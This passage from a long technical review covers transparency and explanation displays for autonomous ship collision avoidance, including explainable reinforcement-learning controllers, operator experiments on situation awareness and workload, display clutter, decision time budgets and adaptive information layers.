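Huang and colleagues tested the system only in computer simulations, so nobody knows how quickly an operator can read the plot. They compared 14 types of algorithm and concluded that only velocity obstacles could supply every kind of information they wanted, from a single recommendation to the full set of dangerous manoeuvres. They classed the planner of Johansen and colleagues among those that offer only one answer, although it calculates a cost for all 52 candidates, and Jose and colleagues took their alternatives from a similar planner. A designer could show the 52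 candidates as a grid of 13 courses by four engine orders, coloured by total cost, which takes account of the rules as well as the distance.

### Explaining learned controllers

Some collision avoidance systems use a neural network, a program with many thousands of adjustable numbers, to turn traffic data directly into a rudder order. They do not list or score candidate manoeuvres. Developers train the network by reinforcement learning, letting it steer a simulated ship and rewarding good results. An engineer could inspect all of its numbers and still not know why the ship turned.

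One solution is to approximate the network with a simpler model. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) did this in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* for a network trained to dock a vessel in a simulation of Trondheim harbour. Their decision tree sorts situations by features such as the distance to the berth, with a weighted sum of the inputs at the end of each branch. The tree runs alongside the network and shows how much each input contributed to the thruster commands. The group designed one display for developers and another for seafarers and operators, who have less time and different background knowledge.

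The explanation describes the tree's calculation, which only approximates the network's. The explanation is least reliable where the approximation is poor, and the operator cannot see where that is. The system could compare the tree's command with the network's each time and withhold the explanation when they differ too much. Even a faithful list of inputs does not explain why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. In the running encounter, it might show that the target's bearing had most influence on the rudder, but not why own ship is not slowing down. The docking network did not take the COLREGs into account.

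Yoshioka and Hashimoto (2024), in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance*, built the explanation into the controller. An actor network chooses the rudder angle, and a critic network estimates how good that choice is, which is how the actor learns. They divided the critic into separate parts for reaching the next waypoint and for avoiding each ship, so each score can be read separately. They then subtracted the score for going straight on from the score for the chosen rudder angle, which gives a contrastive explanation with a fixed alternative. In one simulation, the ship turned right after 600 seconds and the score for avoiding collisions rose. After 750 seconds, it turned left and the score for reaching the waypoint rose, although the danger of collision increased.

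The critic does not steer. Its scores show what the actor was trained to aim for, but the actor may have learned this imperfectly, and Yoshioka and Hashimoto acknowledge that these interpretations may not match the controller's intentions. They therefore added a second method, attention, inside the actor. It gives each ship a weight according to its influence on the decision. The weights always add up to 1, so a harmless ship gets nearly all the attention once the others have gone. To correct for this, they multiplied each weight by the critic's score for that ship. In the running encounter, which has a single target, the weight would always be 1 and would give the operator no information.

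When Yoshioka and Hashimoto applied both methods to the same encounter, the results were similar at around 600 seconds but differed between 200 and 500 seconds. Either at least one method was misleading during those five minutes, or the two measured different things. The researchers leave evaluating the methods with experts to future work, so their claim that seafarers can understand the explanations is premature.

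If an explanation attributes a turn to one ship, a direct check is to remove that ship from the input and see whether the rudder order changes. If the order stays the same, the explanation is wrong. Yoshioka and Hashimoto consider methods that alter the input too slow for continuous use, but removing ships one at a time takes only one extra calculation per ship. Developers could at least run this check on a large set of recorded encounters before approval.

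The contrastive explanations of Jose and colleagues have an advantage here because they come from the costs that determined the manoeuvre. They can still be incomplete or badly translated, but an engineer can trace each sentence to a number in the planner. This is a strong reason to use a planner with explicit costs in a system that needs a person's approval, even if a learned controller steers slightly better.

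### Asking in ordinary language

Jose and colleagues suggest conversational software as a next step, so that an operator could ask about manoeuvres not shown on the display. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* includes alternative actions among what software should show its users.

The safest design would use a language model only to interpret the operator's question and would take the answer from the planner. If an operator asked "Why not slow down?", the software would translate this into the condition that speed must be lower than in the proposed manoeuvre. It would then find the lowest-cost candidate that meets the condition, compare its cost with that of the proposed manoeuvre, and reply with the numbers. If a language model wrote the reason, it could produce a fluent answer unrelated to the planner's calculation,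 and the operator could not easily notice.

Translating the operator's question is difficult. "Why not pass behind it?" could refer to either the starboard turn or the reduction in speed, so the software would have to ask which one the operator means or compare both. "Why not pass 2 miles off?" sets a condition on the CPA, which is not one of the five characteristics in the study. The software cannot use the costs to answer "Why don't we call them first?", which three mariners wondered in trial 3. It should tell the operator that the planner did not consider that option, since any other reply would suggest that the planner had considered and rejected it.

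## Testing understanding, workload and reading time

Four mariners liked the explanations that Jose and colleagues showed them, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped them understand the ship's plan. Researchers measure understanding by showing people several versions of a display and checking their answers to questions about the traffic and the plan. They usually also record mental workload and reading time, because a display can improve understanding but still take too much effort or time to use during an encounter.

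### Choosing the encounters

People who see a few similar encounters soon learn the answers. To prevent this, van de Merwe and colleagues used 70 different traffic situations, which a navy-certified navigator built in a desktop simulator. The situations differ in collision type, own ship's duty, amount of traffic, presence of land, and whether the target is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre. Half are of low complexity, which here means that own ship can turn in any direction, while obstacles rule out some manoeuvres in the rest.

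| Variant | Head-on | Crossing | Overtaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision type only | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| No collision | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Own ship stands on | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Target restricted | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Land nearby | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 22 | 24 | 24 | 70 |

Because 12 of the situations involve no collision, participants can't score full marks by always answering "collision". That answer would still be right for 83% of the full set, so a researcher who picks a smaller sample should include a larger share of harmless encounters. The head-on column has no stand-on cases because both vessels must normally turn.

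Two other navigators, with an average of 6.5 years' experience, then spent a day and a half checking the set. For each situation they said whether own ship was on a collision course, which type of encounter it was and what own ship should do. They also rated its realism, complexity and likelihood on a seven-point scale. The researchers discussed any differences between these answers and the intended ones, and revised the situations.

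This check means the answer key does not rest on one person's opinion, but it probably also makes the test encounters easier than real traffic, because those on which two navigators disagree may be revised. Such a workshop might change or remove the encounter with a target on a course 16° from opposite, which one program classifies as crossing and another as head-on, although an operator would need the most help with a case like that.

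### Freezing the scenario

The usual test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). The researcher stops the simulation at a moment the participants cannot predict, blanks the screens, and asks about what they were looking at. The simulation then continues, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record.

Suppose the researcher freezes the running encounter after five minutes, when the system plans to turn 30° to starboard once the target is 3 miles away. The questions might be these:

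| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where is the target, and which way is it heading? | 4.2 miles to the north-east, heading west |
| 2 | Which vessel must keep clear? | Own ship |
| 2 | Which type of encounter has the system assigned? | Crossing |
| 3 | When will own ship turn? | In a little over four minutes |
| 3 | Which vessel will pass ahead of the other? | The target |

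The scores need correcting for lucky guesses before anyone compares them. If a proportion *p* of the answers is right and *g* is the proportion that guessing would get right, a common correction is:

corrected score = (p − g) / (1 − g)

A participant who gets 70% of the questions right scores 60% after correction for guessing when each question has four possible answers, but only 40% when each has two. "Give way or stand on?" has two possible answers, so it takes many more trials to show that a layer helps participants answer it.

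SAGAT can overstate what a transparency layer achieves. An operator who has just read "CR" beside the target can answer the third question without comparing any bearings. The answer shows that the operator read the label, but not that they would have noticed if it were wrong. Researchers can distinguish the two by also asking for information that is not on the display, such as which way the target's bearing should move after the turn.

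The freeze method can also understate awareness, because participants have to answer from memory while the screens are blank, and an operator who knows where to find the CPA has no need to memorise it. After the first freeze, participants also know what sort of question to expect, and may start memorising ranges and bearings instead of supervising the ship.

A cheaper method is to have people rate their own awareness afterwards. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, combines three ratings:

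SART = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

Someone who rates understanding at 5, demand at 3 and supply at 5 scores 7 on SART. If heavier traffic raises demand to 6 and nothing else changes, the score drops to 4, although the person understands the situation just as well. SART therefore includes something close to workload. People also cannot rate their awareness of a vessel they have not noticed.

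The two methods can give different results for the same display. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of 17 experiments, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe one experiment that used both. SAGAT showed that transparency improved awareness, but SART showed no effect. The reviewers suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

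### Measuring workload, reading time and opinion

The best-known workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually from 0 to 100. The simplest version averages the six ratings. If a display raised mental demand by 12 points and left the other ratings unchanged, the average would rise by 2 points, and a researcher who reported only the average could easily miss the change.

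Individual scales can also be misleading. In one experiment in the 2022 review, more transparency raised the NASA-TLX score, mainly because ratings of physical demand rose. The experimenters thought that participants might have counted reading the extra text as physical work. Looking only at mental demand would have shown a much smaller increase in workload.

People also give their ratings after the task, when a short peak of effort may already have faded. Eye-tracking records effort as it happens, but longer looks at a symbol can mean either interest or difficulty. Two of the reviewed experiments measured how long people looked at the displays, and the time grew with transparency in only one of them.

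Time to comprehend is the time from when a situation appears until the participant has understood it. It is useful only alongside a check that the participant's answer is correct, because the fastest participants may be those who stopped reading too soon. A longer time is not always worse, since an operator may spend it finding a problem with the plan. The measure excludes the time an operator takes to notice the alert and turn to the right ship.

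Opinion surveys are easier to run than other studies, but they give weaker evidence about understanding. For *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) surveyed seafarers and nautical students online, and 66 of the 166 people who opened the survey completed it. Participants saw still images of a clear encounter and then a crowded one, first without help and then with the output of a simulated assistant, which included scores for how much speed and rudder mattered to its decision.

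Trust hardly differed between the two encounters, and participants said that the output was easy to understand. They mostly disagreed that they had changed their intended action after seeing it. This does not show that the explanations failed, because the assistant always recommended the correct action and most respondents had already chosen it.

Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions rise and fall together, was above 0.9 for the trust questionnaire but only about 0.6 for the one on explanations. A further analysis separated the explanation questions into three distinct groups, so a single average score would have mixed different opinions, such as whether the output was easy to follow and whether people would act on it.

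### The experiment with 34 navigators

*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload* (van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, 2024) reports how 34 nautical navigators interpreted information from an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. Four levels of transparency varied how much they could see of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

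The main results were these:

- Awareness rose with transparency.
- Mental workload did not rise with transparency.
- Navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning.
- Higher complexity lowered awareness, raised workload and lengthened comprehension time, whatever the level of transparency.
- Level 2 awareness was an exception. With more transparency, navigators understood the system's reasoning well even in complex traffic.

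The last result is the most encouraging, because an operator is most likely to lose track of what the software is doing when traffic is complex. It is also the most open to the objection about labels. A navigator who can read the encounter type and the most dangerous target on the screen should do well on questions about the system's reasoning, however many obstacles surround own ship. The gain is real, since an operator needs to know how the system has interpreted the traffic, but part of it may come from reading the labels rather than from judging the traffic better.

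The finding on workload needs a different kind of caution. An experiment that finds no increase can only rule out increases large enough for it to detect. If each navigator saw two versions of a display and the researchers compared the two workload scores, the smallest change they would detect four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly:

d = √(7.84 / n) = √(7.84 / 34) ≈ 0.48

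Here *d* is the average change divided by the standard deviation of participants' changes. If that standard deviation were 15 points on a 100-point scale, an average increase of less than 7 points would often go undetected. An increase that is small with one ship might matter to an operator watching three.

The extra reading time is compatible with the unchanged workload. When nothing forces people to hurry, they can take longer over the additional information without working harder at any moment. Under time pressure they would have to work harder or leave something unread. The group concludes that transparency has merit as a design principle for supervision, but that developers should be careful about extending it to time-critical uses.

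The delay matters more in encounters that leave the operator less time. In the running example, the operator has a little over nine minutes between detection and the planned turn, so ten more seconds of reading would take up less than 2% of that time. If the operator had only one minute, the same ten seconds would take up a sixth of it.

Van de Merwe's group designed the test so that navigators acted as supervisors, interpreting what the system was doing and evaluating how understandable each situation was. The group treated applying the results to a dynamic encounter as a separate question. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whether navigators can read these layers, but weaker evidence about how an operator would use them as the range closes and the plan changes.

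### Seven students with only a suggested route

The experiment in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships* (Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset, 2023) put participants under time pressure but gave them much less information. Seven final-year deck officer students, each with at least two years at sea, imagined they were in a remote operation centre in charge of eight ships. They knew where the ships were but not what was happening around each one. When a ship needed someone to check its intention, the system raised a red flag and the student went to a full-size bridge simulator, arriving at least 60 seconds before the ship had to manoeuvre.

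The bridge had a 120° view, a radar and two electronic charts, one of which showed the suggested manoeuvre as a dotted red line. The autopilot followed the line unless the student stepped in. The students did not know that an experienced navigator, rather than planning software, had drawn each route beforehand. Each student completed eight scenarios based on real traffic in a Norwegian fjord crossed by a coastal ferry route. In four of them, a better manoeuvre than the suggested one was available.

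Afterwards the students marked their answers on a line, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100%:

| Question | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the system | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| Reliability | 61% | 19% | 98% |
| Trustworthiness | 58% | 32% | 71% |
| Comfort in relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16% | 75% |
| Ease of understanding how it reached its suggestion | 59% | 21% | 78% |
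| Importance of understanding its reasoning | 87% | 65% | 100% |
| Understanding of how it builds its own situation awareness | 40% | 11% | 69% |

The spread of the ratings is more informative than their averages. All seven students saw the same eight scenarios, yet one rated the system's reliability at 98% and another at 19%. The student who gave 98% also gave the lowest rating, 11%, for understanding how the system built its awareness of the traffic. Seven people are too few to show a pattern, but this student trusted the system highly without knowing what it had detected. Two of the seven said none of the suggestions were misleading.

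The students said that simple suggestions needed no explanation, because anyone who looked at the traffic and knew the COLREGs could see the reason. Five of them found the reasoning much harder to follow when the system was allowing for more than one ship.

In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard, and the suggested route passed behind the first and then turned to port to increase the distance from the second. Students thought the route would turn to port at once and cross ahead of both ships, which a give-way vessel should avoid under Rule 15. This was one of the four scenarios in which a better manoeuvre was available, but the students had also misread the suggested one. Time marks along the route line might have prevented the mistake.

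All seven students asked for a trial function that would run the situation forward and show the outcome. Four wanted to know which rule the system had applied and why it considered the manoeuvre correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted a list of manoeuvres in order of priority. These requests match much of the information in van de Merwe's analysis layer, although the students had not seen it.

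Madsen and colleagues collected ratings and interviews. They did not report how often the students followed the four poor suggestions, and they did not include a comparison group with a fuller display. The experiment is therefore useful mainly for its set-up, which is closer to a remote operator's job than most experiments are. The students did not know the traffic beforehand and had to act within minutes, on a ship that would carry on without them.

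### Madsen's layers for the three levels of awareness

In a later study, Madsen and colleagues provided what the students had asked for. They designed transparency layers around the three levels of situation awareness, using labels, diagrams and simulations, and tested them in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. They measured awareness with SAGAT and asked participants how satisfied they were with each layer.

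Participants preferred the level 3 layers and tended to become passive in their decisions, and awareness did not improve evenly across the three levels.

The preference fits the earlier requests for a trial function, and the running encounter helps explain it. An operator who sees an animation of the target crossing ahead and own ship passing behind it has most of what they need to approve the turn. With only a label for the target's position or the type of encounter, they would have to work out the outcome themselves.

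That convenience may also explain the passivity. An operator who watches the software's projection does not have to notice the target's course and speed, as someone working out the closest approach would, and may end up with a good idea of what will happen but a poor idea of what it depends on. If the target then turns, this operator has less information for judging what will happen next. The uneven gains in awareness would fit this explanation, but testing it would mean comparing people who made their own projection first with people who saw the software's immediately.

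In a slide presentation, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, Madsen (2024) lists improved level 3 awareness and better performance with transparency layers among the findings of his work, and calls the system's projection the most important element. On the same slide, he also writes that people should refrain from intervening when necessary. The slides give no figures and do not link each point to a particular experiment.

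An operator who understands a planned manoeuvre is hard to tell from one who passively accepts it. Suppose two operators let a 30° turn to starboard go ahead. One has checked the target, the rule and the room to starboard, and the other has only watched the animation. Both decisions are right, and the action logs would look the same. Researchers can tell the operators apart only by asking them questions, tracking their eyes, or giving both a plan they ought to refuse.

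### What 17 experiments in other fields found

Few experiments cover ships, but researchers have tested transparency on other machines for years. For their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues selected 17 experiments from 1,714 search results across three databases. Nine were military, mostly about unmanned aircraft and support for ground troops. The others covered cars, civil aviation, civil defence, nuclear power and robotics.

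The reviewers concluded that transparency shows promise for improving awareness and performance without adding workload. They limited this conclusion to tasks where people respond to the software's proposals, such as approving a planned manoeuvre, or supervise it with the option to take over, such as by taking control of the ship. The evidence was thinner in the remaining six experiments, where people only watched the software.

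Nine of the 17 measured situation awareness, with mixed results. In one of the clearer gains, people who monitored unmanned aircraft and steered them away from hazards had better awareness when the display showed changes to the flight path, including the path the aircraft was about to take. This is close to drawing a planned track for a ship. People who supervised a small robot gained nothing when its messages added that it was turning to avoid a collision. They already knew that it had seen an obstacle and was turning, so the purpose was obvious. Adding "Turning to avoid collision" beside a ship's planned track would probably help just as little.

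Workload rose in only two experiments, and stayed the same or fell in the others that reported it. The results for response time were more divided, even among experiments with similar tasks. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, one of several experiments on groups of unmanned vehicles, performance rose with each level of transparency, while neither workload nor response time increased. In another of these experiments, operators responded more slowly to the software's plans. The 34 navigators' slower comprehension is therefore neither unique to ships nor inevitable.

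Two features of these experiments limit how far their results apply to ship design. Twelve of the 17 used people who were not experts in the task, usually students or local residents. A novice may benefit from a label that adds nothing for an experienced navigator, and may also take longer to read it. The experiments had between 10 and 176 participants, and the reviewers advise caution about the smaller samples.

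Every experiment also added information cumulatively, with each level containing everything in the one before. If awareness rises at the third level, the results cannot show whether the information added there would have helped without the information added at the second. Three layers of information can be combined in eight ways, including none of them, but a cumulative design tests only four. It does not test, for example, whether operators could do without the system's reasoning if they had its plan and its input data.

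### Three experiments in nuclear control rooms

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments in nuclear power. They are the most useful comparison for remote operators because the participants were licensed professionals who supervised a complex system on simulators of the whole plant.

The first two concerned automation of single components, such as controllers that regulate a valve and interlocks that prevent an unsafe action. In the transparent versions, the display next to each component showed what its automation was doing. Extra displays gave more detail, and some conditions added spoken messages. Crews using the transparent versions responded faster to faults, detected more deviations, reached more of their goals and found the work less demanding.

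The gain in awareness depended on what the messages contained. In the first experiment, operators saw which equipment had failed but not why, and their SART ratings did not improve. In the second, the messages also included the cause, and ratings rose. The equivalent at sea is replacing "AIS target lost" with "AIS receiver has failed, all AIS targets missing", which changes what the operator should look at next.

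In the third experiment, software ran the entire start-up of a cold reactor. The crew monitored the process and stepped in when it was interrupted. Two additional displays showed the current step, what the software had done and would do, and any alerts. Crews without these displays had to infer the software's progress from the state of the plant.

The additional displays did not change awareness, workload, goal achievement or the operators' ratings of their own performance. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less often, probably because the displays drew their attention away from the plant or because they took the software's account of its progress as a sign that all was well. Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about assuming that what works for components will also work for software that acts on its own.

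The third experiment is closer to autonomous collision avoidance. A collision avoidance system detects, judges, plans and steers in sequence, and the operator watches every step instead of using one automated part within their own work. If operators behave as the participants did, a panel that lists each step the planner has completed could make them check the radar less.

### Why the results differ

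These experiments all tested transparency, but they asked people to do different things with it.

| Experiment | Task | Awareness | Workload | Speed or detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 navigators | Interpret the system's plan | Rose | No increase | Slower comprehension when reasoning was shown |
| Unmanned vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency*) | Respond to proposed plans | Not among its main measures | No increase | No slower |
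| Control rooms, experiments 1 and 2 | Run a plant with automated components | Rose in the second only | Fell | Faster responses |
| Control rooms, experiment 3 | Watch software run a procedure, and step in | No change | No change | Fewer deviations detected |

The task explains much of the difference. People judging a particular proposal look for information relevant to it, and a display that provides that information saves them work. The 34 navigators were in a similar position, since each situation came with a question to answer. The crew in the third control room experiment had no question to answer most of the time, so they had to decide for themselves when to look and at what. A remote operator has to do the same until an alert arrives, and then has to judge a proposal within minutes. An experiment that tests only that judgement will tend to find benefits.

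Where the information appears also matters. In the control room, the component information that helped was mostly shown beside the components, while the procedures were on separate displays. Van de Merwe's ship layers use both placements, with labels on the radar picture and tables beside it. If the labels helped but the tables drew attention away from the traffic, an experiment that switched on both at once could not separate the two effects.

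However, location cannot be the whole explanation, because the transparent versions of the component automation also had some dedicated displays and the crews still benefited. The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and the kind of display, so we cannot tell which change removed the benefit. Testing the same start-up software with its progress marked on the plant's own displays would help settle this.

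Time pressure also affects the measures. Someone who can study a scene for as long as they like will probably read all of it, so extra information lengthens reading time. In a live encounter, the operator would instead leave some things unread, and so have lower awareness. The unmanned aircraft and control room tasks continued while people were reading, but in a still picture of an encounter the ranges stay the same however long the reader takes.

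Professional experience probably also affects how much the layers help. A trained navigator can classify an encounter from one look at the radar, so a CR label mainly shows that the software has classified it the same way. For the students in Madsen's first experiment, knowing the rules was enough with one ship but not with two. Layers may therefore be most useful to experienced operators when several ships are involved. Van de Merwe's 70 situations could not show this because each had one conflict.

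### Testing live remote supervision

None of these experiments reproduced a remote operator's whole watch: a long quiet period, several ships, an alert, a plan that may change every few seconds, and control through a communications link. Madsen and colleagues came closest, with seven students who started without knowledge of the traffic. But the students did not sit through the quiet hours that make such knowledge fade, and the suggested route never changed.

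Testing displays during realistic watches is difficult partly because each watch yields few judgements. If each of the 34 navigators judged all 16 situations, the experiment produced 544 judgements. If each had instead stood a four-hour watch with two alerts, the experiment would have taken 136 hours of simulator time and produced 68 judgements, an eighth as many. Differences between displays would then have to be much larger for researchers to be confident of them.

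A workable approach would be to use short scenes to discard the poorer displays and long watches to compare the two or three that remain. For the long watches, the simulator can be set up in advance to log when the operator first opens the ship's display, which targets they select, and how long they take to approve the plan or take over. The researcher can ask two or three questions straight after the decision, while the encounter continues on the screen. Freezing the screen before the decision would warn the operator that something is about to happen.

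Tests should measure the time from the alert until the ship begins to respond to the operator's command. In the running example, an operator who takes four minutes to notice the alert and find the right ship has a little over five left before the planned turn. Time to comprehend would include only the minute or so they spend reading the layers, so a display that is faster to read would shorten the total delay only slightly. If the logs showed this pattern, improving the alert would help more than removing a label.

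## Deciding how much to show and when

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that navigators took longer to understand a plan when the display also showed the reasoning behind it, while their workload ratings stayed the same. Extra layers of information also take up space, and operators can overlook a vessel on the screen without feeling that they are working harder, so unchanged workload ratings do not rule out this problem.

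### Clutter

Display clutter is too many items, or poorly arranged items, on a screen, making it harder to find or read the ones needed for a task. Whether an item is clutter therefore depends on the task. A table of sensor states helps an operator who suspects a faulty radar, but gets in the way of one searching for a small boat's echo.

Researchers usually measure clutter in one of these ways:

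- They count the symbols, or the share of the screen that the symbols cover. This is quick but ignores the arrangement.
- They use software to measure how many edges each small area contains and how much its colour and brightness vary. This gives the same answer every time, but the software does not know which symbol matters.
- They ask people how crowded the display looks. The answers reflect habit as well as the display, since a radar picture that a navigator finds normal may look chaotic to a student.
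- They time people searching for a particular item and count how often they miss it. This comes closest to what matters at sea, but it needs many trials.

On a radar picture 30 centimetres across that covers 6 miles in every direction, a label 10 millimetres wide and 4 high covers about 740 by 300 metres of water, enough to hide a fishing boat's echo. Giving each of six vessels in range a green circle, an encounter type, a vessel type and a duty would add 24 marks, not counting predicted tracks. In the running example, only the four marks on the target would be relevant to the planned turn.

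Workload ratings are a poor guide to this problem because they measure how hard people felt they worked, and overlooking a boat takes no effort. People can also keep their effort steady by not reading part of a crowded screen. In Skraaning and Jamieson's third experiment, control room crews detected fewer deviations with the extra displays while their workload did not change, which fits this explanation.

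*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization* (Idesis, Kassinopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites research on desktop notifications in which the visual importance of the background affected whether people noticed them. Operators may therefore notice an alert over open water but miss the same alert over a busy harbour. Researchers could test a ship display for such effects by adding a small unmarked echo to the picture and comparing how quickly people find it with each layer switched on.

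### A time budget for the running encounter

Reading time matters only in relation to the time available. If own ship turns 30° to starboard at once, the CPA is 1.46 miles. Until she turns, the target gets closer on a constant bearing, so the CPA that the same turn would achieve falls in proportion to the delay:

CPA after a delay of t minutes = 1.46 × (1 − t / 20)

After eight minutes it is 0.88 miles. The same formula gives the latest moment to turn for any minimum CPA:

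latest turn = 20 × (1 − minimum CPA / 1.46)

The choice of minimum CPA also determines how long the operator has to read. For a minimum of 1 mile, own ship must turn within 6.3 minutes, when the target is 3.9 miles away. For half a mile, it has about 13 minutes. For 2 miles it has no time, because even an immediate 30° turn would not achieve that distance.

With the 1-mile minimum, the operator has about 380 seconds. All the figures in the table below are assumptions except one, which was measured in research on cars. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, cite a review in which drivers needed about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over from the automation.

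| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving other work and turning to the alert | 27 | Car drivers |
| Opening the ship's display and finding the target | 30 | Assumption |
| Reading the plan and the reasons for it | 60 | Assumption |
| Deciding | 45 | Assumption |
| Sending the order over the link and seeing that the ship has received it | 10 | Assumption |
| Total | 172 | |

This leaves 208 seconds if the alert starts as soon as the target appears, but only 28 if the system first tracks the target for three minutes to get a steadier CPA. Own ship also needs time to swing. At 10° a minute, the swing reduces the CPA by 0.12 miles, so she would have to start turning 1.6 minutes earlier to make up for it. The operator would then be 70 seconds late, and the ships would pass 0.92 miles apart. A predicted trajectory that ignored the swing would still show 1.03 miles.

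In this encounter, halving the reading time would save 30 seconds, or about 70 metres of CPA. Tracking the target from farther away would save much more. At 8 miles, the target is more than eight minutes from the point where the encounter begins, so the software could finish its three minutes of tracking before the time budget starts. Reading time matters more when a vessel appears late from behind a headland, because the software can't start tracking it earlier.

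A late decision also changes which manoeuvres are still sufficient. With a 1-mile minimum, own ship can wait 6.3 minutes before turning 30°, 8.8 minutes before slowing to 6 knots, and 12.9 minutes before turning 60°, again ignoring her response time. After 6.3 minutes, the operator needs to know that the approved 30° turn is no longer enough. The display could show these limits beside the manoeuvres, but only as a warning, because waiting until a limit is reached would break Rule 16.

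### How much warning to give

In the simulator experiment, seven deck officer students had one to two minutes between the notification and the planned manoeuvre, and the system took no action during that time. The experimenters chose this window because an earlier notification would have relied on a less accurate prediction, with more false or missed alarms, while a later one would have left too little time to assess the traffic.

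Under the table's assumptions, both windows would close before an operator who needs 172 seconds had decided. But some students took control much sooner, in one case after 15 seconds. Several who took over unnecessarily said they wanted to carry out the manoeuvre as quickly as possible. They may have objected to the wait rather than the plan, so a button to start the planned manoeuvre immediately might have prevented some of these takeovers.

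The system can give a longer warning without interrupting the operator for longer. In the running example, it could mark the target quietly at first detection and sound the alert once the track has settled. An operator who happened to be looking would gain three minutes of warning, and a busy one would not have to respond to a prediction that might soon change.

### Everything always on, or a minimum with more on request

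Designers can ration information in several ways, which differ mainly in who or what decides when a layer appears.

| Strategy | Before the alert in the running encounter | At the alert | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything always on | Track, labels, tables and sensor states | No change | The designer, in advance |
| Minimum layer, more on request | Track, duty, next course and speed | No change until the operator asks | The operator |
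| Layers triggered by the situation | Track, duty, next course and speed | The analysis layer appears | A rule about the traffic |
| Layers adapted to the operator | Depends on the operator's state | More or less detail | An estimate of workload or attention |

With a permanent full display, operators never have to know what to ask for, and they learn where everything is. Some experimental evidence also supports it. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled their group's experiments on a task in which people choose an unmanned vehicle for a mission with advice from software that is sometimes wrong. Higher transparency made people faster and more accurate in using the advice, and lowered their perceived workload. However, choosing between vehicles is probably more like comparing options in a list than searching a radar picture, so the pooled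 result provides little evidence about hidden echoes.

The usual alternative is to show a little information at first and let the operator open the rest. The mariners in Jose and colleagues' study disagreed about when explanations helped, which is a reason to let each operator choose. Tatasciore and colleagues' two new studies compared a fixed low level of detail, a fixed high level and a level that participants could choose for each mission. Participants chose more detail on 41% of missions, mostly those they found harder, but their decisions were no more accurate than with either fixed display. The fixed high level did not improve accuracy in these studies either, though it shortened decision times.

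People asked for more information when a mission seemed difficult, but the risk of the decision did not affect how much they asked for. For ships, this is more worrying than the lack of a gain. When the system has missed a vessel, such as the undetected fishing boat on own ship's new track, its plan often looks easy, so the operator is unlikely to ask for more.

On-request display is therefore safe only for information that operators can know they lack. An operator who wonders why own ship is not slowing down can ask for the comparison. The factors behind the safe speed and the full target tables can also be shown on request. Sensor failures and the age of the data, like the marks on detected vessels, should always be visible, because an operator who does not know that the radar has failed will not ask about it.

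### Layers triggered by the situation

A third approach is for the software to choose how much to show based on the traffic. For example, it could add the analysis layer when the CPA falls below the minimum, when a second vessel affects the planned manoeuvre, or when an encounter lies within a few degrees of the boundary between two rules. The running example would meet only the first condition, so the operator would see an explanation of one crossing. If another vessel approached from port and affected the manoeuvre, the software could also show the duty towards each vessel and which vessel determined the turn.

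Triggering explanations automatically keeps the screen clear when there is little traffic, and operators do not have to recognise that they need help. But the software that decides whether to explain a situation may also have misread it. It will not trigger an explanation for a vessel it has missed, or for a crossing vessel it has confidently classed as overtaking.

Triggers also need to keep the layer from flickering on and off. IMO's standards allow the measured CPA to be wrong by half a mile or more even after three minutes of steady tracking, so the measured CPA of a target whose true CPA is 1 mile could cross a 1-mile threshold repeatedly. A designer could switch the layer on below 1 mile and off only above 1.7 miles, or keep it on the screen for a minimum time.

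Hiding the layer as soon as the trigger clears can remove useful history. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, describes 18 alarms for low lubricating oil on the cruise ship *Viking Sky* between five and nine one morning in March 2019. The engine control room acknowledged each alarm, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the engines shut down automatically and the ship drifted to within a ship's length of grounding. A screen that showed only current alarms would have hidden the morning's pattern. In collision avoidance, a target might similarly set off five short warnings in ten minutes, so a count beside its symbol would be worth the space.

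### Layers adapted to the operator's state

Workload can rise suddenly when automation does something unexpected that the operator cannot understand, so some researchers want displays to adapt to the operator as well as the traffic. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed 14 empirical papers and found that the emphasis had moved from constant high transparency towards adaptive transparency. They also describe the wider findings on transparency as mixed. This shift in what researchers recommend does not establish that operators make better decisions with adaptive displays.

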